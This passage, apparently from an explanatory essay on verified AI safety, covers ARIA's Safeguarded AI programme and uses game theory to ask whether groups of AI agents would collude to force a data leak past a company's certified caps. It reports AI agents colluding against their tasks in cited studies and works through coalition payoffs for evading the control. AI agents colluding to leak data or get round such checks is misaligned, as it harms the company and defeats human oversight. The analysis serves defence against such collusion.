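The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest project to grow out of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann now directs. It originally aimed to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to train special models to write proofs. It would put more effort into general verification tools, which could be used for auditable multi-agent systems, among other things.

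Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million to this work and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as machines write and check more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. For the company, this means shifting effort from the formula to the table of conditions.

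### Able to collude, or better off colluding

The certificate does not cover groups of four, which can force a leak. The company might still argue that such groups have no reason to do so. Rational verification, which Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues set out in a 2021 article, studies such arguments. It gives each agent a goal or payoff and examines what happens when agents pursue their own interests.

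The simplest version uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A stricter version uses the core, a set of outcomes from which no coalition can gain by deviating together. A deviation counts if it makes every member better off whatever the agents outside the coalition do, so the test depends on both what the coalition can force and what its members prefer.

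Suppose each agent earns 10 points for a day's ordinary work. A leak is worth 60 points, which the colluders share equally, but an agent whose card helped to pay for it earns nothing for ordinary work that day. No agent can cause a leak alone, so everyone doing ordinary work is a Nash equilibrium. But four agents can force a leak and get 15 points each instead of 10, so that equilibrium is not in the core, which a check of individual incentives would have missed.

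If the leak is worth only 40 points, four colluders get 10 each and gain nothing, and larger groups do no better. Three would get more than 13 points each, but they cannot force the leak. In this case the caps stop groups of up to three and larger groups have nothing to gain, so the company no longer has to assume that at most three agents will collude.

The answer also depends on how payoffs add up over time. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) combines ATL with mean payoffs, which are averages over an endless run. A single gain of 15 points does not change this average. If the company shuts colluders down after a leak, their average falls from 10 to 0, so they have no reason to collude even when the leak is worth 60 points, although an agent that cares only about today's total still has a reason to.

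This approach relies on someone knowing the payoffs and on agents following them, which they may not do. Some agents on OpenAI's message board risked their own tasks for the group, and many of Cahyono's pairs went on colluding without a reward. A gamble can also be attractive without counting as a deviation. For example, two agents with records and a permit might send in the hope that a third will join them, although they cannot guarantee a gain. The company can use incentives to make collusion by larger groups less likely, but the claim about groups of three is safer because it holds whatever the agents want.
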